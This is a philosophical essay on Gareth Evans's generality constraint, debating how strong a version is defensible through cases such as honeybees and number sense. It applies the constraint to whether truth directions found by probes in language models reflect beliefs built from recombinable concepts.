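# The Generality Constraint and Machine Belief: Do Truth Representations in Language Models Have Recombinable Concepts?

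## What does the generality constraint say?

The generality constraint is a principle about what it takes to have a thought, proposed by the British philosopher Gareth Evans (1946–1980). Roughly, someone who can think that Paris is old, and who also has some conception of being large, must be able to think that Paris is large. If that person can also think about Lyon, they must be able to think that Lyon is old. Philosophers have since used the principle to test which creatures have concepts, and as a premise in arguments about how the mind works.

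The generality constraint also bears on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Computer scientists look inside these programs for states that differ between true and false statements, and some regard such states as candidates for beliefs. A human belief seems to consist of concepts that the believer can use again in other beliefs. It is much less clear whether the states inside a language model are also made up of reusable concepts, and Evans's constraint is a way to make that question precise.

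### Evans's statement of the principle

Evans died at 34, leaving *The Varieties of Reference* unfinished. John McDowell edited the manuscript, and the book appeared in 1982. Evans discusses the constraint on pages 100 to 105, starting from a claim that hardly anyone would dispute. Thinking that John is happy has something in common with thinking that Harry is happy, and something else in common with thinking that John is sad. The hard part is explaining what these common elements are.

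Evans preferred to explain the structure of thoughts by appeal to abilities, rather than to sentences in the head that share a mental word for John. He held that thoughts have structure through "being a complex of the exercise of several distinct conceptual abilities". In *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*, Grzankowski (2022) identifies this remark as the core of what has become the standard theory of thought. A person who thinks that John is happy exercises an ability to think about John and an ability to think of something as happy. That person uses the same ability to think about John when thinking that John is sad or bald.

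Evans states the principle on page 104. Anyone who can think that a is F must also be equipped to think that a is G, whatever property G may be, provided they have some conception of it. Taken literally, this lets only the predicate vary. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, point out that Evans clearly meant the subject to vary as well, because a footnote on the same page places each such thought where "two series of thoughts" cross. One series keeps the predicate and changes the subject (a is F, b is F, c is F), and the other keeps the subject and changes the predicate (a is F, a is G, a is H). With three cities and three predicates, the series are the columns and rows of a grid.

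| | is old | is large | is on the sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paris** | Paris is old | Paris is large | Paris is on the sea |
| **Marseille** | Marseille is old | Marseille is large | Marseille is on the sea |
| **Lyon** | Lyon is old | Lyon is large | Lyon is on the sea |

Anyone who can think the thought in the top left corner, and has the other four concepts, can think all nine. Two of the nine are false, since neither Paris nor Lyon is on the sea. The constraint still covers them, because a person has to be able to think a false thought to reject it.

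The letters need some care. Evans wrote as if F and G were properties, but Clapp and Duhau argue that they have to be constituents of thoughts, or else the principle comes out muddled. The reason is that a person can think of one thing in two ways. Textor, in *The Semantic Challenge to Russell's Principle*, uses the old example of Hesperus and Phosphorus, two names for the planet Venus. A perfectly rational person who has not learned that they are the same planet may accept that Hesperus shines brightly and deny that Phosphorus does. Such a person has two concepts of one object, and the constraint applies to each. A concept, then, is a reusable part of thoughts, such as the part common to "Paris is old" and "Paris is large". (Evans reserved the word for the predicate side and spoke of an "Idea" of an object. Later writers generally call both of them concepts.)

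Evans concluded that knowing what it is for "a is F" to be true "must be the result of two pieces of knowledge", one about the object and one about the property (p. 106, quoted in Lievers, *The Structure of Thoughts*). On his view, grasping "Paris is old" requires combining two pieces of knowledge that one could also use separately. This is a much stronger claim than that people can usually rearrange their thoughts.

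Evans limits the constraint in a footnote, with a "proviso about the categorical appropriateness of the predicates to the subjects". On a natural reading, a person who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. Evans also concedes on page 105 that the constraint may be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms". Grzankowski gives examples of harmless exceptions, in which a blow to the head might stop someone forming a particular thought, or the thought might be too traumatic. Duhau (2009), in *Conceptuality and Generality*, makes the related point that the constraint concerns competence (what a thinker can do in principle), not performance on a given occasion. Philosophers dispute how much more to concede, and *The generality of particular thought* defends a weaker version of the whole constraint.

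Evans thought that many states that represent something do not satisfy the generality constraint, which would rule nothing out if they all did. To work out where a sound comes from, the brain uses the speed of sound and the distance between the ears in its computations, but that doesn't mean it can represent the speed of light or the distance between two trees. These representations are available only for locating sounds. Grzankowski also cites the philosopher Martin Davies's example of a creature that has a detector for hawks diving on beetles but none for beetles diving on hawks. The creature's state concerns hawks and beetles, in a sense, but it has no separate parts for hawk and beetle that the creature could swap around.

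Ordinary seeing is a more contested case. Someone looking at a chart of colour patches may see that X matches Y, because they are side by side, but be unable to see whether X matches Z at the far end of the chart. Grzankowski takes this as a failure of generality in vision. Duhau is sceptical of a similar example from the philosopher Richard Heck, because a viewer who does not see a match under some conditions might still have the capacity to see it. If so, the example shows a limit on performance and does not violate the constraint. This is a good objection, and it applies to any attempt to infer from a few failures that a system lacks an ability.

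### Forty abilities or four hundred dispositions

Suppose a small language has 20 names of cities and 20 predicates, which gives 400 sentences of the form "a is F". Ada and Ben both understand all 400. Ada has 40 separate abilities, one for each name and one for each predicate, along with a grasp of what it means to put a name and a predicate together. Ben has 400 separate dispositions, one per sentence. It is as though he had memorised a phrasebook in which "Paris" in one entry had nothing to do with "Paris" in the next.

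An examiner who tested only the 400 sentences would find no difference between Ada and Ben. But if both learn a new city, Ada acquires one ability and immediately understands 20 new sentences, while Ben must memorise 20 new entries. If they then learn "is larger than", a predicate that takes two names, the original 20 cities give another 400 sentences, including those that compare a city with itself. Ada again needs one new ability, while Ben needs 400 new dispositions. In general, for n names and m predicates that take one name, a thinker organized like Ada needs n + m abilities, and one organized like Ben needs n × m dispositions. With 10,000 names and 10,000 predicates, that is 20,000 abilities or 100 million dispositions.

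Forgetting would also be different. If Ada loses the concept of Marseille, she loses the row of 20 sentences about it at once, whereas Ben could lose "Marseille is old" and keep the other 19.

The example adapts one in Evans's 1981 paper "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge", where 10 names and 10 predicates form 100 sentences. Evans compared a theory that lists the meanings of all 100 sentences with a theory that has 20 axioms, one for each word, and a rule for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings to the same sentences, so Evans had to explain what could make it true that a speaker tacitly knows one and not the other. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post on the debate that followed, his answer was that how speakers acquire and lose the capacity to understand the sentences is evidence of its underlying causal structure.

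In the 1981 paper, however, Evans denied that this tacit knowledge was a kind of belief. It shows up only in speaking and understanding a language, and the speaker need not have the concepts a theorist would use to describe it. So finding 40 reusable states instead of 400 separate ones is evidence of structure, but a system could have such structure without having thoughts.

Ben covers the whole grid, so he would satisfy the constraint if it required only coverage. But as Grzankowski explains, Evans and the philosophers who followed him wanted to know what it is about thought that lets a person who can think that a is F and that b is G *thereby* think that a is G and that b is F. Ada can think the recombined thoughts because she can think the original ones. Ben just has a complete list, which could as easily have had gaps. The philosopher Jerry Fodor later based an argument about the architecture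 of the mind on a closely related property, systematicity, which means that the ability to have some thoughts comes with the ability to have others built from the same parts.

### Entertaining a thought and believing it

So far the grid shows only which thoughts a person can have, not which ones they accept. Philosophers use "content" for what someone thinks. The contents at issue here are propositions, which can be true or false and which a person can believe, doubt or suppose. A proposition is different from a sentence, since an English speaker and a French speaker can assert the same proposition in different words. Textor, borrowing a distinction from the logician Arthur Prior, separates what we think from what we think about. If someone thinks that Mont Blanc is a high mountain, the proposition is what they think, and the mountain is what they think about.

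An attitude is the stance a person takes towards a content. If Ada believes that Marseille is old, Ben doubts it and a historian supposes it for the sake of argument, they have three attitudes to one proposition. To entertain a proposition is to have it in mind without necessarily taking it to be true, and to judge is to take it to be true or false. The logician Gottlob Frege made judging central to assertion. As Lievers summarises his view, a speaker who asserts something judges that the thought expressed is true.

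Evans's principle is about which thoughts a person can entertain. It does not require someone who believes one thing to believe or know anything else. If Ada believes that Paris is old, and has the concepts of Lyon and of being on the sea, then she must be able to entertain the thought that Lyon is on the sea, though she should not believe it, because it is false. She may have no opinion about whether Lyon is old. Someone who knows ten of the 400 facts, and has never considered the other 390, can satisfy the constraint completely. Being unable to grasp a question about a new combination would violate the constraint, but a wrong answer is not enough to show a violation, since it may come from ordinary ignorance.

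Clapp and Duhau note that, for Evans, entertaining a thought requires knowing what it would be for the thought to be true. They also mention less demanding readings, for instance that the thinker need only recognise the thought as the kind of thing that can be true or false. Evans's own standard was high, but it applied to thinking, not to talking. Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, explains that, for Evans, a speaker can pick up a name in conversation and use it to refer to someone while being unable to think about that person at all. Thinking about a thing requires the ability to tell it apart from everything else, and Evans listed some ways of having that ability: perceiving the thing now, being able to recognise it, or knowing facts that distinguish it. Grush also imagines someone silently repeating a sentence in a language they do not understand. The names in the sentence still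 refer to things, but the person acquires no beliefs about those things. This case is awkward for anyone who wants to find thoughts in a system that processes only text, because processing a sentence about Paris does not amount to having a thought about Paris.

On the structured view of content that Evans and others favoured, believing that a is F means standing in a certain relation to a proposition, which requires exercising the concepts a and F and combining them. If this is right, a believer must already have the abilities that the generality constraint is about.

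### Activations, probes and truth directions

A language model is a program that predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe the steps with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "Orleans" can take in information from "New". A small neural network then transforms the list at each position. The prediction of the next token depends only on the final list at the last position, so everything relevant in the prompt has to reach that list by then. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

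An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and position. In a real model, this list has thousands of entries.

Training adjusts a language model first to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, and later to give answers that people rate highly. Neither stage aims at truth. Some critics conclude that language models cannot have anything like beliefs, because all they do is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but humans still track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. A language model might likewise come to track the truth because doing so helps it predict what people write. This reply keeps open the possibility that language models have something like beliefs, which is all Herrmann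 and Levinstein claim for it.

Researchers usually look for truth representations with a probe, a small classifier separate from the language model. A researcher collects statements whose truth value is known, runs each through the model, and saves the activation at one point, for example at the last token in a middle layer. The researcher then trains the probe to sort these activations into true and false, and tests it on statements not used in training. The probe receives only the activations, not the text of the statements. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person considering a claim believes it.

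The simplest probes are linear. Each activation is a point x in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and the probe computes a score

$$s = w \cdot x + c$$

where w is a list of weights, one for each entry, and c is a constant. If s is positive, the probe outputs "true", and otherwise it outputs "false". Suppose, to keep things small, that activations had only two entries. Two true statements produce (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two false ones produce (1, 3) and (0, 2). With w = (1, −1) and c = 0, both true statements score 2 and both false statements score −2. The direction in which w points is a truth direction, a line through the space along which true and false statements separate. Real activations are less tidy. They also have so many dimensions that, with only a few hundred examples, some direction will separate almost any labelling of them, including a random one. Testing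 on new statements is therefore essential.

Finding such a direction is not enough to show that a model has a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a difference between the two groups of points may reflect some property other than truth, and that a model might encode truth in some way other than a simple direction. They also require that the model use the difference. In their sense, an internal representation of truth is a mechanism by which the model can tag a sentence as true or false and then use the tag, with whatever else it has computed, to produce its output.

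But a sentence is not a proposition, and Evans's grid is useful here, although he wrote nothing about such machines. A researcher might run all 400 statements about cities through a model and find a direction that separates the true from the false. The model may be organized like Ada, with one representation of Paris that contributes to all 20 statements about Paris and one representation of being old that contributes to all 20 statements about age. The truth direction would then mark the truth status of the proposition they make up. Or the separation may come from a regularity over whole statements. For example, activations might differ because true statements resemble strings that were common in the training text, with no reusable representation of Paris or of age involved. The statements could separate in the same way in either case, so the separation alone doesn't show whether a truth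 direction marks propositions that the model builds from concepts or sorts whole statements.

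## Why accept the constraint, and how strong a version is defensible?

Evans held that the constraint follows from what it takes to think about an object at all. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke criticised this argument but gave a different justification for the constraint in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). How well these arguments support the constraint depends on what it demands, and philosophers have used the same name for principles of very different strength.

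### Evans's argument and Peacocke's

Evans divides the knowledge of what it is for "Paris is old" to be true into two pieces, one about the object and one about the property, because of his view of objects. As Lievers explains it, Evans took an idea of an object to be part of a conception of a whole world of such objects, each distinct from the rest. For every kind of object, there is a general answer to what makes one such object distinct from another. For a physical thing, the answer is roughly its kind and its location at a given time, and for a number, it is its position in the number series. Evans called the answer for a particular object its "fundamental ground of difference". Someone who thinks of an object as the one with that ground of difference has a "fundamental Idea" of it.

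The generality comes from how the two parts combine. Having the concept of being old means knowing what it would be for any object, identified in this fundamental way, to be old. Having an idea of Paris means knowing what it would be for one of those objects to be Paris. "Paris is old" is then true if one of the objects is both Paris and old. Because the first piece of knowledge is not specific to Paris and the second is not specific to age, a person who also has an idea of Lyon can combine it with the concept of being old without any further knowledge.

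This asks a lot of thinkers. Peacocke objected that the argument relies on a questionable theory of identity, and Lievers thinks he has a point, because it isn't clear why a person would need to know what kind of thing an object ultimately is to recognise it again. People wonder whether one chess club is older than another without knowing what would make two clubs the same club. The argument also starts from thoughts about objects, although the constraint covers thoughts of every sort. Lievers traces Evans's high standard to a dispute with Michael Dummett, who had accused realists of relying on a notion of truth that goes beyond anything people could verify. Evans wanted to defend that notion, so he needed a world in which each object has its own ground of difference, whether or not anyone can check it. Someone who isn't engaged in that dispute has less reason to accept the standard.

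Peacocke's version does without fundamental Ideas. It uses the notion of a semantic value, which is whatever a concept contributes to making a thought true or false. The semantic value of the concept of Paris is the city itself. Peacocke takes the contents of thoughts to be made up of concepts, and assumes that anyone who has a concept knows what would make something its semantic value. For a person who can think that Paris is old, and who has the concept of Lyon, the argument then runs:

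1. The person has the concept of being old, and so knows what it is for an arbitrary object to be old.
2. The person understands what it means to combine a concept of an object with a concept of a property, namely that the resulting thought is true if the object has the property.
3. The person has the concept of Lyon, and so knows what it is for an object to be Lyon.
4. The person therefore knows everything required to know what it is for "Lyon is old" to be true, and so can think it.

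Peacocke's account has the advantage of working equally well for numbers, moments in time and things too small to see. Lievers objects that it is too abstract. Peacocke does not explain how anyone comes to know what it is for something to be the semantic value of a concept, and it is hard to see how to explain this without starting from names for things people can perceive. Peacocke himself says that the most basic judgements pick out their objects by perception. Lievers would prefer to begin with a world that already consists of objects with properties, and to derive the structure of thoughts from that.

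The argument also depends heavily on the word "arbitrary" in its first step. Suppose a child applies "old" to people but has no idea what it would be for a city to be old. On Peacocke's account, the child does not yet have the adult concept. That may be right, but it means that generality is already part of what he means by having a concept. Grzankowski says something similar about theories that descend from Evans. They include a general ability to combine concepts because the constraint requires one, so they do not reduce generality to anything more basic, and he doesn't think they were meant to. The arguments give good reason to believe that a thinker with fully general concepts will satisfy the constraint, but much less reason to believe that every creature with thoughts has such concepts.

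In *The generality of particular thought*, Imogen Dickie objects to two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and offers a new argument for a weaker one. She discusses the claim that a person who can think that a is F can also think other thoughts about a, and apply F to other things, "for some reasonable range" of cases. Everyone needs some such phrase, but it is hard to say what range is reasonable.

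### Three settings

Clapp and Duhau argue that the generality constraint is a template for many principles. In their schema, a subject who has the requisite sort of ability to entertain a thought in the requisite way must also be able to entertain, in the same way, the requisite number of its relevant grammatical variants. A variant replaces one part of the thought with another. The schema has no definite content until someone fills in these phrases, which means settling three things.

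| Setting | What it fixes | Easy to satisfy | Hard to satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability** | What counts as being able to have a thought | The subject would have it under some conditions, however unusual | The subject can have it whatever the current stimulus |
| **Entertaining** | What counts as having a thought in mind | Recognising the thought as well formed | Knowing what it would be for the thought to be true |
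| **Substitution** | Which variants count, and how many the subject needs | At least one | Every grammatical variant |

On the first setting, Clapp and Duhau read a 2009 paper by Elisabeth Camp as requiring that a creature be able to think a thought independently of any particular stimulus. An animal that could represent a hawk only while a hawk was in view would not qualify. Evans set the second high by requiring the thinker to know what would make the thought true. He also set the third high in his official statement, which covers every predicate the thinker has a conception of, but he then lowered it by excluding inappropriate categories and conceding that the constraint may be an ideal. Grzankowski notes that Richard Heck says only that a person who can think the original thoughts can "typically" think the recombined ones.

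Which variants count affects how many the constraint can plausibly require. Requiring all of them is more plausible when the range is narrow, because there are fewer chances to fail, while requiring only some is more plausible when the range is wide. Philosophers who require all the variants therefore look for ways to exclude awkward cases, which those who require only some don't need to do.

The strongest version of the constraint is implausible. Clapp and Duhau adapt an example from the philosopher John Searle. Most people have a fairly good idea of what it would be for "Obama passed the health care bill" to be true. "The health care bill passed Obama" is just as grammatical, but someone who reads it without context has no idea what would make it true. If entertaining a thought means grasping its truth conditions, and having a thought requires being able to entertain every grammatical variant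 of it, then ordinary adults can't think that Obama passed the health care bill. Charles Travis raised a similar doubt in 1994. Clapp and Duhau read him as arguing that, if thinkers must grasp the truth conditions of all the relevant variants, normal people do not entertain many of the thoughts they seem to have.

The constraint becomes trivial if every requirement in it is made as weak as possible. Suppose that entertaining a thought requires only recognising it as a well-formed item in one's own system of mental representation, and that the only variants that count are rearrangements of the thought's own parts. Clapp and Duhau imagine a creature whose thoughts, like the entries in a phrasebook, have no internal parts. Its thoughts can't be rearranged, so there are no variants it could fail to entertain, and it satisfies the constraint automatically. Ben, with his 400 separate dispositions,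 could be such a creature. Clapp and Duhau use the case against Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that thoughts must have internal structure because thinking is systematic. On the weak reading, thinking can be systematic even if thoughts have no internal structure.

A useful version of the constraint therefore has to be strict in some respects and lenient in others. Most of the dispute has been about the third setting, starting with sentences that are grammatical but absurd.

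### Whether Caesar could be a prime number

Under Evans's proviso, someone who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. Peacocke's account has a similar restriction. As Grzankowski explains, Peacocke's "arbitrary object" must fall within the predicate's "range of significance", and Caesar is presumably outside the range of "is prime".

In a 2004 paper, Camp argued for dropping the restriction. She held that absurd sentences can express thoughts, and that competent thinkers can grasp them and ought to be able to. Her main reason is that we can draw inferences from such sentences. If Caesar is a prime number, then Caesar is a number, and some prime number was stabbed in the Senate. People use inferences like these to understand metaphors such as "Life's but a walking shadow", and it is hard to see how they could if the sentence expressed no thought.

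Her opponents' view has a long history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term for sentences like "Saturday is in bed" and took them to be meaningless. This became orthodox in the 1940s and 1950s, and most linguists still seem to hold that such sentences are grammatical but meaningless. The logician W. V. Quine disagreed, calling the view "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that category mistakes are not even grammatical, in which case they would fall outside the constraint without any special proviso. But "John dreamt that the number two is green" is a good sentence and "John dreamt that rides boy the on" is not, which suggests that grammar doesn't exclude category mistakes. This doesn't settle whether they express thoughts, though if the report of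 John's dream is true, there would seem to be something he dreamt.

The proviso is also hard to state. A typical dictionary defines a category mistake as assigning to something a quality that can properly be assigned only to things of another category. If "properly" means "truly", the encyclopedia points out, then "two is odd" is a category mistake, because oddness can be truly assigned only to odd numbers. A thinker would then not need to be able to entertain that thought, which is absurd, since anyone who knows that two is even must be able to reject it. Context also affects what sounds like a category mistake. "The priest is pregnant" sounds like one to people who assume that all priests are men, but ordinary to everyone else.

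Camp's arguments seem stronger than the orthodox ones, but we can test for generality without settling this dispute. Grzankowski sees only theory-driven reasons for a ban on the thought that Churchill is prime, and he limits his own discussion to thinkable thoughts, whichever those are. A tester can likewise leave out combinations whose meaningfulness is disputed. The meaningfulness of "Lyon is on the sea" is not in dispute, so a thinker who has the concepts involved but can't entertain that thought fails the test.

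### Bees and the case for a weaker version

In *Invertebrate Minds*, Peter Carruthers accepts that humans can combine any concept with any other, but denies that thinking requires this ability. He attributes it to a separate human capacity for creative supposition, which children use when they pretend that a banana is a telephone, and adults use when they work out the consequences of doing one thing rather than another. Supposition is useful only to a creature that already has beliefs, draws inferences from them and makes plans, so Carruthers concludes that minds came before unrestricted recombination.

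Carruthers still requires some recombination. If a creature can think that a is F, there must be some other b for which it can think that b is F, and some other G for which it can think that a is G. Similarly, a creature that can think that a is next to b must be able to think this of some other things, and to think that a stands in some other relation to b. Otherwise, he says, we would have no good reason to believe that the creature's thoughts have parts, or that those parts affect what it does.

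*Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* (2009) uses the example of the honeybee. A bee might be able to think that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive, and that the brood chamber is above it, but not that there is nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber. Bees navigate by the sun outside the hive and by gravity and smell in the dark inside it, and they may have no way to combine the two kinds of spatial information. Such a bee would fail a version of the constraint that required every combination, but it could easily satisfy the weak version.

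There is good evidence that bees recombine information about places outside the hive. Randolf Menzel and colleagues caught bees that were about to set out for a feeder, released them at random points some distance away, and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew the course they would have taken from the hive, then flew in loops, and finally headed straight for the hive, or for the feeder and then the hive. Carruthers takes the direct flights to the feeder to show that a bee can work out a course to a known target from any landmark it knows. In other experiments, bees that had found sugar solution on a boat in the middle of a lake danced to direct others to it. None of the others went, although plenty flew to an equally distant site on the shore. As the experimenters moved the boat towards the far shore, more and more bees flew to it. The bees seem to have combined the location given by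 the dance with what they already knew about the lake.

Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, argues that honeybees do not satisfy the generality constraint, and that Carruthers also fails to show that they meet the conditions for having one concept rather than another. Clapp and Duhau, by contrast, argue that Carruthers's bee does not fail even the strong version. The constraint covers only well-formed combinations, and if bees have two systems of spatial representation, each with its own grammar, then "nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber" is not well formed in either of them.

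Clapp and Duhau are right that the constraint needs to be relative to some system of representation, but their reply needs evidence for separate systems apart from the missing combinations. Otherwise, every missing combination could be taken to show that its parts belong to different systems, and no creature could ever fail the constraint. The phrasebook creature would just have one system per thought. In the bee's case there is such evidence, since the animal uses the sun in one place and gravity and smell in the other. It would still be odd to conclude that this bee meets a demanding standard of generality, because it has two compartments of thought and its concepts recombine freely at best within each.

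Carruthers's account of supposition is plausible, but a defender of Evans can question its use here. Evans's constraint concerns which thoughts a thinker can entertain, and entertaining a thought without accepting it is close to what Carruthers means by supposing. The defender may say that a creature that can believe things but never consider them lacks something essential to thinking, while Carruthers would say it lacks only a late and useful addition. Evidence about bees can't settle this disagreement, because both sides may agree about everything bees do.

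### A detector and a sense of number

Davies's creature, with its detector for hawks diving on beetles, fails the weak version as well as the strong one, because no other animal can take the place of the hawk or the beetle in its one state. Carruthers describes a similar case in nature, the Australian digger wasp, which builds an elaborate tower over its nest by following a fixed series of routines. Each routine ends when the wasp perceives that a stage is complete. The wasp cannot carry out a minor repair, and it makes no adjustment when an experimenter buries the tower in sand. Carruthers suggests that the wasp may perceive without thinking.

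If the creature in the hawk example also had detectors for beetles diving on hawks, hawks diving on hawks and beetles diving on beetles, it would cover every combination of the two animals in the two roles. It would then pass the strong version if coverage were enough. But each detector is a separate device, like each of Ben's dispositions. So both versions must also require that the thinker reaches the new thought by using the abilities it already uses in the old one.

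Jacob Beck (2011), in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, uses a harder case, the rough sense of quantity that humans share with many animals. Psychologists call the system behind it the approximate number system, which estimates how many things there are without counting (Clarke 2023, *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*). How reliably it distinguishes two numbers depends on their ratio, not their difference, a pattern known as Weber's law. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke showed six-month-old infants displays of 8 dots until they lost interest. The infants looked longer again when the display changed to 16 or 4 dots, but not when it changed to 12. Infants who had seen 16 dots reacted to 32 and 8, but not to 24. By nine months, infants can tell apart numbers in a ratio of 2 to 3.

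To see how this threatens generality, suppose that an animal can tell two numbers apart only if the smaller is at most nine tenths of the larger. It can represent that 38 is less than 50 (a ratio of 0.76) and that 40 is less than 50 (0.8), but not that 38 is less than 40 (0.95). It seems to have all the necessary parts, since it can represent 38, 40 and one number's being less than another, but it can't combine them. If conceptual states have to recombine, these states are not conceptual. Beck holds that such representations don't recombine systematically and could not.

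Gray (2014), in *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content*, replies that the example gets the animal's concepts wrong. Animals probably do not have the concept of 38, but they could have a concept of 38ish. Gray argues for a "diffuse" account, on which 38ish is less than 50ish but not less than 40ish. If that account is right, the animal can think that 38ish is less than 40ish, but the thought is false. The reply fails if the concepts are more precise, so that 37ish counts as less than 38ish, and Gray concedes that such concepts could not meet the constraint. There is a risk of choosing the diffuse account just because it gives the desired result.

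Clarke replies that these representations do have parts that recombine. The psychologist Hilary Barth and colleagues showed five-year-olds a group of blue dots that moved behind a block, then a second blue group that did the same, and then a group of red dots. The children said whether there were more blue dots in total or more red ones, and did better than chance. Clarke argues that they couldn't have done this if their minds had registered only "more" or "less" for each pair of groups, because two such judgments can't be combined into a total to compare with a third group. They needed fairly specific quantities that they could add and then compare. Children also compared dots with a series of sounds as accurately as they compared dots with dots, so the quantities were not tied to vision.

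The threshold of nine tenths is a simplification, and removing it weakens the case for a failure of generality. Under Weber's law, comparisons become gradually less reliable as two numbers get closer, with no sharp cutoff. In Barth's experiments, children were most accurate at a ratio of 4:7, less accurate at 4:6 and least accurate at 4:5. Clarke suggests that noise in the way the system extracts number may be enough to explain the pattern. An animal that picked the smaller of 38 and 40 slightly more often than chance would be having the recombined thought but often getting it wrong, as one would expect from a system with reusable parts and noisy inputs. Its errors would reflect limits of performance rather than competence. Noise can't explain the hawk detector's limits in the same way, because no amount of repetition or clearer viewing would let it represent a beetle diving on a hawk.

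### Two versions to apply to a machine

The phrasebook creature satisfies a constraint that is weak in every respect, so a version for machines should keep strict requirements for what counts as an ability and as entertaining a thought, and vary only the number of substitutions required. The following formulation is a reconstruction from these debates.

A language model computes only in response to text, so it can't meet Camp's condition by thinking unprompted. The nearest equivalent is that it can entertain a proposition in different wordings and in many contexts, such as a question, a story or a request to suppose something, and not only in response to one familiar string of words. A failure does not count if it disappears once the tester removes an obstacle, such as a confusing sentence or a very long text. To entertain a proposition, the model must represent what would make it true, so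 that it can, for example, work out what follows from it, but it need not accept the proposition. It must also entertain each new proposition by using the concepts it uses in the old ones, not through a separately learned response.

Write E(a, F) for "the system can entertain the proposition that a is F" under those conditions. The strong version is then

$$E(a,F) \;\Rightarrow\; E(b,F) \text{ and } E(a,G), \text{ for every } b \text{ and every } G \text{ among its concepts,}$$

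leaving out combinations whose meaningfulness people dispute. The weak version is

$$E(a,F) \;\Rightarrow\; E(b,F) \text{ for some } b \neq a, \text{ and } E(a,G) \text{ for some } G \neq F.$$

Suppose a system has concepts of 20 cities and 20 predicates. If it can entertain one proposition, the strong version requires that it can entertain all 400, because applying the constraint once gives the rest of that proposition's row and column, and applying it again gives the rest of the grid. The weak version requires only 40, provided that each concept appears in at least one proposition. The system could divide its concepts into ten compartments, each with two cities and two predicates, and never combine concepts across them. Carruthers's bee, with its two compartments, is much closer to the strong version than such a system is.

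Evans concedes that the constraint is an ideal, so the strong version is a standard that a system can approach by degrees. A system that could entertain 390 of the 400 would presumably come close enough, and one that could entertain 60 would not, but none of these philosophers says where to draw the line. The weak version is a minimum, and if a system doesn't meet it, there is little reason to think that its states have conceptual parts at all.

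Anyone who applies either version needs to decide beforehand which concepts the system is supposed to have and which combinations of them are legitimate. Otherwise it is too easy to explain away a failure by calling the missing combination a category mistake or by assigning its parts to separate systems of representation. One can also redescribe the concepts, as Gray does with numbers, so that no combination is missing. Any of these explanations may be correct in a given case, but each needs support from something other than the failure it explains.

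## Does belief require recombinable concepts?

The generality constraint is about entertaining thoughts, so it takes a further argument to turn it into a condition on belief. The following version is a reconstruction that starts from the structured view of content, which Evans favoured:

1. To believe something is to have an attitude towards a proposition.
2. Having an attitude towards a proposition requires grasping it, which takes concepts.
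3. Concepts recombine, so anyone who can use a concept in one proposition can also use it in others.
4. Therefore, a state that does not draw on recombinable concepts is not a belief.

In *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019) describe a mainstream position on which genuine thought requires concepts that combine with one another. They note that many authors want evidence of such concepts before attributing beliefs to an animal. By the same reasoning, a truth direction in a language model that only sorted whole sentences would not pick out beliefs, however well it separated true sentences from false ones.

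Each premise looks harmless on its own, partly because the word "concept" can change its meaning between them. If concepts recombine by definition, it is not trivial that grasping a proposition requires them. If a concept is just whatever ability a thinker uses to grasp a proposition, then grasping one obviously requires concepts, but some creatures might use abilities that don't recombine. On either definition, the argument needs the substantial claim that the abilities a believer uses to grasp one proposition must also work in grasping others.

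### Must believers grasp propositions with parts?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers treat belief as an attitude towards a proposition. This view doesn't by itself require believers to grasp the proposition. Someone who weighs 70 kilograms stands in a relation to the number 70, but they don't have to grasp the number to weigh that much, because numbers are just a good way of comparing weights. Donald Davidson and Robert Stalnaker both suggested that propositions might play a similar role for beliefs. We would use them to describe and compare people's states of mind, and the believer would not need to grasp anything. A defender of the argument can reply that people understand what they believe, while nothing similar is true of weights. That seems right for adults who can say what they believe, but the dispute is about whether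 it holds for every believer.

Stalnaker also denied that propositions have parts. He took the content of a belief to be a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been. The content of the belief that Paris is north of Marseille is the set of worlds in which Paris is north of Marseille. "Marseille is south of Paris" is true in the same worlds, so it expresses the same proposition. No part of that set corresponds to Paris or to the relation "north of".

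This account handles half-formed beliefs well. A small child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before understanding what doctors are, and it is hard to say exactly when the child acquires the belief. Stalnaker could say that the child rules out some of the possibilities in which Daddy is not a doctor, such as those in which he drives a bus, but not yet all of them. It is less clear what the structured view implies about someone who has only part of the concept of a doctor.

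The account does much worse with mathematics. "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" are both true in every possible world, so on this account they have the same content, and anyone who believes one believes the other. Stalnaker replied that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences, so that believing 1 + 1 = 2 is believing that the sentence "1 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth. Few philosophers have accepted this reply. It also reintroduces some structure, because sentences have parts, and a person with beliefs about sentences presumably has to recognise those parts.

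Even philosophers who think beliefs are representations inside the head need not think those representations have structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an organism that enters one state, alpha, when P is true, and another, beta, when P and Q are both true. Alpha and beta have nothing in common apart from what they indicate. Fodor's argument from systematicity was meant to rule this out for human minds, on the grounds that structured representations best explain the systematicity of human thought. It doesn't show that an organism with states like alpha and beta would have no beliefs.

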